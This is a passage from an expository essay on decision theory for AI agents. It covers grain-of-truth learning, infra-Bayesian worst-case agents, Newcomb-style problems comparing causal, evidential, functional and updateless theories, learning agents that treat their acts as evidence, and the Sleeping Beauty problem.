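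*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction beyond two actions and completes the proof for the case that Kalai and Lehrer studied. When players do not know which game they are in, dogmatic priors can still stop them from learning. Leike and colleagues give an example from matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second player loses two rounds out of three but never switches, because its prior makes it expect a worse result from trying anything else.

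Thompson sampling solves this problem. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such agents approach equilibrium in any computable game, whether or not they know the game.

The result is not yet a design for real agents. It sets no limit on how long learning takes, and the agents may reach an equilibrium in which they all defect. They must also consult the same oracle, which in effect determines what they expect of one another, so agents from different developers would have to agree on one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions and therefore treat their choices as evidence of what similar agents will do.

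### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory that allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the best worst case.

A hypothesis of this kind can be true without being complete. For example, it might require every odd-numbered toss to land heads and place no restriction on the others. An agent that learns this can win every bet on the odd-numbered tosses, even if the rest follow a pattern too complicated for it to model. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, includes hypotheses that restrict the results of one recommended action and allow any result from other actions.

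To see how such an agent chooses, suppose a machine and its alarm came from one of two factories, and the agent has no basis for assigning a probability to either.

| Situation | Chance if from factory 1 | Chance if from factory 2 | Payoff if the agent repairs after an alarm | Payoff if it never repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, fault | 20% | 10% | 6 | 0 |
| Alarm, no fault | 60% | 10% | 6 | 10 |
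| No alarm | 20% | 80% | 10 | 10 |

Repairing after an alarm has an expected payoff of 6.8 in factory 1 and 9.2 in factory 2. Never repairing has an expected payoff of 8 in factory 1 and 9 in factory 2. The agent plans never to repair, because that plan's worst case is 8 rather than 6.8. A Bayesian agent would first have to choose a credence for each factory, and would plan to repair after an alarm only if its initial credence in factory 2 was above about 86%.

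Now the alarm sounds. If the agent conditionalizes each distribution, the chance of a fault is 25% for factory 1 and 50% for factory 2. Leaving the machine alone is worth 7.5 for factory 1 and 5 for factory 2. Repairing is worth 6 in both cases, which beats the worst case of 5 for leaving it alone, so the agent would abandon its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent keeps the original probabilities of the situations that are still possible and adds an offset for the expected payoff of those the alarm has ruled out. Here the offset is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for factory 1 and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for factory 2.

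| Act after the alarm | Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4.8 + 2 = 6.8 | 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Leave alone | 6 + 2 = 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 8 |

These are the same totals as before the alarm, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling does not change the order.

An agent that decides by the worst case prefers bets with known odds, and Elga and Gustafsson showed how to exploit this preference. The offset should protect the agent, since an agent that expects to keep to its plan has no reason to pay to avoid information. But Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies here too, because the agent's choice depends partly on payoffs that it knows it can no longer get.

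Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that AIXI's beliefs can be read as sets of distributions. Some programs stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. The missing probability could represent the agent's death or ignorance about what comes next. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, while a risky one gives 2 but loses half of the remaining probability each time. The first reward has a weight of ½, and each later one counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky action has a value of ⅔, so the safe action is better. If it means ignorance, and the lowest possible reward is 1, always choosing the risky action has a value of at least 4/3, so the risky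 action is better. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

### Tests against Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which the agent repeatedly picks one of a few options. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of them, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

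In one test, agents chose between two arms, like the levers of slot machines, in each round. The first gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these priors favoured the first arm. This is weak evidence for the new method because, as the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

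Another test used a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the rewards depend on the agent's policy. A predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave an open box containing 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box yields 10α on average, and taking both yields 1 + 10(1 − α). The two are equal at α = 0.55, and the agent switched from both boxes to one at that point. Worst-case reasoning made no difference here, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, including how the predictor would respond to each.

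In the most informative test, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as a set and planned for the worse of the two. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent got than one that knew which world it was in.

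| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

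### The price of assuming the worst

The results are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds in a typical safe world, earning about 0.3 per round when 0.7 was available.

On the same figures, the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian agent should therefore avoid that arm if its credence in a risky world is above 4%. The agent that did so badly had a credence of 1%, and one that started at 5% would probably have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. Assuming the worst protects against a designer's greatly underestimating a danger, but so does giving the danger a slightly higher prior probability.

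Guarantees about learning are also weaker for infra-Bayesian agents. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns which set of distributions belongs to each option. She measures the loss against the payoff that the true sets guarantee. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that natural axioms support worst-case choice, but that this worst-case standard is easier to meet than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. An agent can meet it and still miss a good option. For example, in the test with changing probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent would have stayed with the second arm even if the first had paid more for thousands of rounds.

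The designer still has to decide what goes into the set. If it includes Leike and Hutter's punishing world, the agent will never deviate from the policy as long as obeying guarantees any reward at all, which makes it even stricter than an agent with the dogmatic prior. If the set includes a disaster after every action, all actions have the same worst case and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. Infra-Bayesian agents can combine sets with ordinary probabilities, as the one in the trap test did, so the designer can reserve worst-case reasoning for dangers that are hard to estimate and impossible to undo.

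A hidden fault that costs 10 is probably not such a danger. If the agent knew only that the chance of a fault was between 10% and 40%, it would repair every machine, because leaving one alone could have an expected cost of 4. If the true chance was 20%, repairing every machine would cost an average of 1 more per machine than leaving them alone.

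## Working out what an act changes when others predict it

A manufacturer that runs the agent's program in advance may skip the final inspection if it sees that the agent always makes repairs. The repair happens after that decision, so it can't cause it, but the two are still connected. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat such a connection.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already examined the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take only that box. The agent knows all this, including how often the predictor is right, but not what it predicted.

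| Act | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the highest expected utility. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The formulas differ only in the probabilities:

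EDT: EU(A) = P(s₁ | A) × U(A, s₁) + P(s₂ | A) × U(A, s₂) + …

CDT: EU(A) = P(s₁) × U(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × U(A, s₂) + …

This form of the CDT formula applies to states that the act cannot influence. When the act can influence a state, CDT uses the probability that the state would come about if the agent did A.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. An EDT agent calculates an expected payoff of R × $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for taking both, so it takes one box if R is above 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $900,000 and $101,000. At 51%, they are $510,000 and $491,000, so the agent gives up a certain $1,000 even though the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

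A CDT agent's choice cannot change whether the opaque box is full, so the agent evaluates both options using the same credence p that it is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more, so the agent takes both whatever p and R are.

### The case for taking both boxes

The causal argument is stronger than it may seem from those dollar figures. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to get as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whether she saw a million dollars or nothing. The agent knows this without asking her, so it is hard to see how ignoring her advice could be rational.

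Evidentialists answer that agents who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists accept this but deny that it settles which choice is rational. They argue that an agent that leaves with $1,000 could not have gotten the million, and one that leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor rewarded the second agent for being disposed to take one box, and did so before the agent chose. Among agents facing identical boxes, those that take both always get $1,000 more.

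Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to make it obvious that the causal answer, taking both boxes, is right by using a realistic predictor. EDT recommends taking one box even when the predictor is only modestly accurate, so the predictor needs no special powers. It could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. Giving up the $1,000 does not change a person's category, and Neal thinks it is plainly a mistake.

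He also shows how easily an example stops being a Newcomb problem. In a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, gets $1,000, and says that otherwise she would have had nothing. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. An EDT agent who knew this would take both too, although the story seems meant to make fun of her. EDT recommends taking one box only as long as the agent can't work out the prediction from something else it knows.

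A program that can inspect itself may not meet that condition. In another of Neal's examples, half the participants take one box with a probability of 80% and the other half with a probability of 20%. A predictor who can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on the 80% plan can infer that the box is full, and EDT then favours both boxes. (Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant, and he recommends one box there because the participant might be the simulation.)

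### When an act is only a symptom

A medical example seems to count against EDT. Suppose that a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The lesion gives them a 40% chance of cancer, which has a utility of −100, and smoking has a utility of 5 for those who enjoy it.

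Half of all smokers have the lesion, but only about 6% of non-smokers do. An EDT agent that uses these figures values smoking at 5 − 20 = −15 and not smoking at about −2.4, so it gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds 5 whether or not the agent has the lesion.

Evidentialists reply that the agent has ignored evidence it already has. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which an agent can notice before it decides. If half the people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, then smoking is worth −15 and not smoking is worth −20, so EDT also recommends smoking.

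Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, unintentionally gives this reply some support. He writes the problem as a set of equations, one for each variable, and adds variables for the agent's decision theory and its model of the world. If the agent follows EDT or CDT, those two variables determine its act. If the lesion affects neither, it cannot affect whether such an agent smokes, and in a population made up entirely of such agents the link between smoking and cancer would vanish. The reply is weaker for an agent that cannot observe its own motives, and a trained program may be such an agent.

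It also fails to help in a case that AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use against EDT. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A reliable predictor knows whether the termites are there and sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay. The letter explains this rule. Once the owner has the letter, paying is excellent news because it means that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays.

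| Policy | Expected cost of termites | Expected payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | $10,000 | $990 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Paying has no effect on termites. It only means that letters arrive at healthy houses instead of infested ones. A CDT agent refuses and saves $990 on average.

### Judging the theory instead of the act

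Decision theorists who agree on all these figures still disagree about who is right, partly because they are judging different things. Sjölander asks which theory a policy-maker should promote if everyone would then follow it. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if the choice of theory affects people only through their acts and their models of the world are correct. In Newcomb's problem, the theory can also affect the prediction. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two boxes from people who follow CDT than from the same people following EDT. Compared with CDT, EDT gains Δ × 1,000,000 on average and loses 1,000, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001.

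This largely reconciles the two papers. Neal's predictor looks at schooling and blood pressure. Teaching a participant a new decision theory after the examination would change neither, so Δ is zero and the participant should take both boxes. If the predictor instead runs an agent's source code, replacing that code before the predictor reads it also changes the prediction, so Δ is close to 1. A program's designer is usually in the policy-maker's position, because they pick the decision theory before anybody reads the code. It can therefore be right to build an agent that takes one box even if Neal is right about what a person in front of the boxes should do.

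### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory under which the agent itself reaches the answer its designer would want. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they propose that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. If a predictor has run the same function, its prediction varies with that output, just as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer, though neither affects the other.

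A functional agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's code. It smokes in the lesion case, because no gene depends on what the function returns, and it refuses to pay the letter writer. It therefore avoids the drawbacks of both older theories in these examples.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 on the forum LessWrong. An updateless agent uses its original credences to find the best policy and does what that policy prescribes for its situation, instead of revising its credences and then picking the best act. Many supporters combine the two theories.

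Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, also from 2009, shows where updatelessness makes a difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy with an imperfect predictor, provided it is equally accurate about payers and refusers and is right more than 50.5% of the time. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying will cost it $100 and bring it nothing, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse, but an updateless agent pays.

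Like an infra-Bayesian agent, an updateless agent counts payoffs that it can no longer get, so Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies again. A partial answer is that before the toss, anyone building an agent for such encounters would want it to pay, although a designer who already knew the result would not.

That answer makes the agent's behaviour depend on whose credences count as original. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, with even digits standing for heads. An agent that has not calculated the digit may give even and odd a credence of one half each and endorse paying. Once it has worked out that the digit is odd, should it still act on its earlier credences? Updateless theory needs a rule for how much knowledge to set aside, including mathematical knowledge, but has no generally accepted one.

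### The objections of Schwarz and MacAskill

Two philosophers published detailed criticisms of functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, and that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children, although he already exists and his choice cannot change that.

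One can reply that Schwarz's comparison is unfair, because a son who follows CDT does well here only because his father followed a different theory. If father and son always followed the same theory, there would be no sons who follow CDT to compare. But this reply doesn't answer Schwarz's main complaint. Even if it is good to be the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, and worth taking steps to become one, it does not follow that the choice itself is rational for somebody who has nothing left to gain from it.

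William MacAskill (2019) gives a sharper example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand box is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to choose the right-hand one. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to go right and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand box. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its actions again. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left-hand box, which saves it $100 but burns it to death.

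Defenders of the theory respond by comparing policies. An agent disposed to go left meets a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, while an agent disposed to go right pays $100 nearly every time. Going left is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on the stated error rate. If the agent values its life at $10 million, the two policies are equally good at an error rate of one in 100,000. No real agent could be sure that an unknown predictor is that accurate and that the note is genuine, so a designer has a practical reason to make the agent go right even if the functional argument is sound.

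MacAskill also doubts that the theory gives definite answers. Two calculators could be identical except that one was made for a country where people write negative numbers without a minus sign and positive numbers with one. Whether they compute the same function depends on how people read the display. It can be unclear in the same way whether a predictor is running the agent's function or something that merely correlates with it. If the predictor relies on nationality, because people from one country tend to take one box, a functional agent takes both boxes. Supporters can accept this result, which matches Sjölander's calculation when Δ is zero. They still have to say what happens when a predictor uses a rough model of the agent's reasoning, which is probably the usual case.

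Functional decision theory also has a mathematical gap. A function that returns "one box" for a given input cannot return "two boxes" for it, but an agent using the theory has to work out what would follow if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to do this. The problem also affects practical work. Meulemans and colleagues study learning agents that reason about their similarity to others, but leave out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise for a series of decisions.

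### Paying to stay uninformed

Agents that choose more than once can also get the benefits of a good policy by making a plan and keeping to it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this with a case called Pay for Ignorance. An agent wants only paperclips. It can give up 90 of them or none at the first stage, and one or none at the second. Yesterday a predictor that is never wrong analysed the agent's program, and awarded it 100 paperclips in advance if it was going to give up one at the second stage. The agent learns the prediction before the second stage only if it keeps its 90 paperclips at the first.

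| First stage | Second stage | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 90 | Give up one | 99 |
| Keep the 90 | Give up none | 0 |
| Give up 90 | Give up one | 9 |
| Give up 90 | Give up none | −90 |

If an EDT agent does not know the prediction, it faces a Newcomb problem in the second stage. It gives up the one paperclip because doing so indicates that it has the 100. If it knows the prediction, giving up the paperclip indicates nothing new, so it refuses.

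A sophisticated chooser works backwards, as Gustafsson's agents did when they faced a money pump. It works out what it will do at the second stage and treats that as fixed. It would like to keep its 90 paperclips and then give up one, but it foresees that it will refuse to give one up once it knows the prediction. That path leads to 0, while staying ignorant leads to 9, so it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid free information.

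A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and follows it, even if a later step no longer maximises expected utility. It keeps the 90, learns that it has the 100, gives up one anyway, and ends with 99. Gallow adds that a sophisticated agent that could bind its future self would do the same. But the resolute agent is committed only because it made a plan. If it began at the second stage, already knowing the prediction, it would refuse to give up the one. An updateless agent would give it up even then, because it follows the plan it would have made.

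Neither planning nor binding itself helps a CDT agent here. The predictor finished its work yesterday, so by causal reasoning any paperclip the agent gives up is a pure loss. The agent therefore keeps everything at both stages and ends with 0.

### Rewriting oneself before the next prediction

A CDT agent can causally influence predictions that nobody has made yet. Suppose it learns on Monday that it will face two Newcomb problems on Friday, each with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The first predictor copied the agent's program on Sunday and has already filled its box. The second will copy the program on Wednesday. The agent can rewrite itself on Monday.

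In the second problem, rewriting itself has a large causal effect on the agent's expected payoff. If the agent doesn't rewrite itself, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take one box, the predictor will find that out on Wednesday, and the expected payoff rises to $990,000. In the first problem, the same change would cost $1,000 and cause no gain. The agent therefore produces a successor that takes one box from predictors who copied the program after Monday and both boxes from all others.

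The Sunday predictor can foresee this by running the original program, and will probably leave its box empty. The successor therefore does about $979,000 worse in the first problem than an agent that had taken one box from the start. It is also not a functional agent, because it treats two otherwise identical predictors differently based on when they copied a file.

Critics of CDT think it is a flaw in the theory that its followers would replace it at the first opportunity. Its defenders answer that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and this doesn't show that sailing towards the Sirens was a good idea. If someone pays agents for a disposition to choose badly, acquiring the disposition is rational and the choice is still bad. For a designer, when the agent changes matters more than whether CDT counts as flawed. A CDT agent may change how it decides soon after release, which makes tests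 of the original less informative, and the change comes too late to affect predictions made by anyone who already has a copy of the original. It is easier and safer to settle how the agent should respond to predictors before release.

### Learning agents that treat their acts as evidence

In all these examples, the agent already knows how its choice and the prediction are related. A real agent would have to learn this, and Meulemans and colleagues built a theory of agents that learn it. An ordinary Bayesian agent revises its hypotheses about its environment when it observes something. Their embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and it also revises them after its own actions. Its embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward when each action counts as evidence about which universe it is in. This is EDT applied step by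 step. Meulemans and colleagues chose this approach partly because it permits new forms of cooperation, and partly because today's large AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily calculate the effects of an intervention.

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players care only about the current round. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation always raises it by 2. An agent begins with a credence α that the other player is an exact copy of it, and otherwise expects the other player to follow a randomly drawn policy. If its current credence in a copy is c, choosing to cooperate raises the probability of the other player cooperating by c. This adds 2c to the agent's expected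 payoff, which outweighs the loss of 1 when c is above one half, so the agent then cooperates.

Suppose two such agents meet, and α is 20%. Both defect at first. Each matching round is evidence that they are copies, because two unrelated policies would probably have diverged by then. Once the chance that a random policy would have defected in every round so far drops below 25%, c passes one half. Both agents then switch to cooperation in the same round and never go back. If α is too low, c never reaches one half and they defect forever. The threshold for α is about 9% if a random policy has a 10% chance of defecting in every round.

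The paper also proves a general theorem that in repeated games where the players see each other's moves, embedded agents whose hypotheses include the truth will approach a state in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs and predicts the actual course of play almost perfectly. Cooperation between copies can be such a state, although no Nash equilibrium of a single-round prisoner's dilemma allows it. Permanent defection can be one too. The theorem doesn't determine which is more likely, which depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different ones of similar complexity.

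In the example, an impostor could exploit an agent that cooperates on this basis by defecting along with it until it switches, and then continuing to defect. The agent would lose 1 in the round in which it switches, but it would also learn for certain that the other player was not a copy, since a copy would have switched too.

The guarantees are weaker when agents cannot see everything and must learn what their rewards are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies can then be stable for some set of beliefs. As with a dogmatic prior, an agent that expects disaster from cooperating never tries it, so it never finds out that it is wrong. Ordinary Bayesian agents can reach the same cooperation as the embedded agents if they start with enough credence that the environment copies their moves. They then cooperate because they wrongly think they control the other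 player, whereas the embedded agents think it resembles them.

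## Assigning probabilities to who and when one is

An agent may know that its world contains an exact copy of itself but not know which of the two it is. Philosophers use the term "self-locating belief" for a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to a belief about what the world is like.

### Knowing all the facts except one's own place in them

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) adds that if he had forgotten he was John Perry, he could even have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept walking. Only the belief "I am making a mess" explains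 why he stopped and rearranged the sack.

David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which god he is. A program could be in a similar position if it were one of two identical copies on different servers and had complete records of both, but could not tell which server it was running on.

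Lewis's solution was to assign credences to centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a particular person and time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. This causes a problem for conditionalization, although Lewis thought in 1979 that it would change decision theory very little. Conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero. At 11:30, a professor with a noon meeting is certain that it is not yet noon, so if he only ever conditionalizes, he can never come to believe that noon has arrived. The rule suits questions whose answers stay the same, such as the atomic number of lead.

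Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Under one, an agent's credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday must equal its credence on Wednesday that it is raining today. Under another, the agent first updates its credences in claims whose truth does not change with time, such as "it rains on Wednesday", and then works out its other credences from those. These rules are easy to apply when the agent knows how much time has passed, but they give different answers when someone may have reset its memory.

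### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced philosophers to the standard example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening before the second. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The problem is to decide what credence she should then have that the coin landed heads.

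Elga specifies that the drug returns Beauty's beliefs to the state they were in just before she fell asleep, so the problem carries over exactly to a program. An operator saves the program's state to a file on Sunday and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the operator restores the program from the file on Monday. If it lands tails, the operator restores the program on Monday, shuts it down without saving, and restores it from the same file on Tuesday. The program has no access to a clock.

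Elga argues that when Beauty wakes, she should assign probability 1/3 to the coin having landed heads. There are three possibilities: the coin landed heads and it is Monday, it landed tails and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday.

Suppose first that she learned the coin had landed tails. The two remaining awakenings would seem exactly alike to her, and the same facts about the world would hold in both, so she should give each a credence of ½. Learning that the coin landed tails would only rule out heads and scale up her credences in the other two awakenings by the same factor, so those credences must have been equal before.

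Now suppose the researchers wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. This doesn't change the experiment, because they wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands. If they tell her that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be ½, since the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. This news removes only the possibility of tails and Tuesday, so heads and Monday must have had the same credence as tails and Monday. All three credences are therefore equal, so each is 1/3.

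Frequencies point the same way. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, about 500 awakenings follow heads and about 1,000 follow tails.

Elga acknowledges that the result is strange. Beauty falls asleep with a credence of ½ in heads, certain that she will wake with a credence of 1/3, although she will learn nothing that rules out a possible world and her reasoning will be sound. This violates the Reflection principle, which requires an agent that foresees such a credence to adopt it now. Elga explains that the day was irrelevant to Beauty's credence in heads when she fell asleep, but is relevant when she wakes. Her credence in heads is then ½ conditional on its being Monday and zero conditional on its being Tuesday. Since she gives Monday a credence of 2/3, her overall credence in heads is 1/3.

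### Lewis's answer and the double halfers

Lewis replied in 2001 that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once with exactly these experiences, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, and her credence in heads should stay at ½. He agreed with Elga that the two awakenings after tails should get equal credence, which leaves ¼ for each.

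His view has an awkward consequence. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rescales her credences of 1/2 in heads and Monday and 1/4 in tails and Monday to 2/3 and 1/3, so that they sum to 1. If the researchers don't toss the coin until Monday evening, she is then two-thirds confident that a fair coin no one has tossed yet will land heads.

"Double halfers" keep the credence in heads at ½ before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Bostrom proposed an early version, which he called a hybrid model, in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*. Under one rule that gives this result, Beauty rejects a possible world only if her evidence rules out every awakening in it. She then divides each remaining world's credence among the awakenings that are still possible there. Learning that it is Monday rules out neither the heads world nor the tails world, so their credences do not change.

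| View | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday | Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Michael Titelbaum found a case that is a problem for double halfers too. Suppose the researchers also toss a coin on Tuesday that affects nothing. Beauty wakes and wonders whether today's toss lands heads. A double halfer's credence that it does is ½ (for today being Monday and the toss landing heads) plus half of ¼ (for today being Tuesday), or 5/8. A thirder's is 1/3 plus half of 1/3, or ½. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, argues that double halfers have to let Beauty match her credence to the known chance for "Monday's toss" but not for "today's toss", a difference that is hard to justify.

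### Why the dispute continues

Most published papers favour 1/3, but halfers still dispute the arguments for it. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, objects to the argument from frequencies. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody concludes that the coin lands heads a third of the time. Zhang also rejects Elga's second step. If the toss takes place on Monday evening, Beauty can infer from learning that it is Monday that the coin is still untossed, but she can't infer this if the toss took place on Sunday. In the Sunday version, Zhang calculates that her credence in heads should be 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. But the calculation starts from a credence of ½ in heads and Monday, which is the number in dispute.

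*Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains* (Tarłowski, 2025) makes the point about frequencies more precise. If we run the experiment every week and list the awakenings in order, the chance that an awakening follows heads is ½ for the first, ¼ for the second and 3/8 for the third, and it settles towards 1/3. The long-run share is therefore 1/3, but it doesn't follow that 1/3 is the right credence in an experiment that happens once. Tarłowski leans towards ½. A thirder can answer that Beauty doesn't know whether her awakening is the first.

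Berry Groisman suggests that both sides are right about different questions. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin, putting one green ball into a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The chance of putting in a green ball is 1/2 on each toss, but the chance of later drawing a green ball from the full box is about 1/3.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, also separates two questions, but defends Lewis's answer to one of them. He grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. He then asks how she should plan on Sunday to revise her beliefs, given that she may lose information, if she wants the new beliefs to be as accurate as possible. We can see how this works by taking the squared error as the penalty for inaccuracy. A credence of x in heads has a penalty of (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and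 x² if it landed tails. After tails, Beauty has the same credence on two occasions, and the best plan depends on how she combines them:

Average the two penalties: ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is lowest at x = ½

Add the two penalties: ½(1 − x)² + ½ × 2x², which is lowest at x = 1/3

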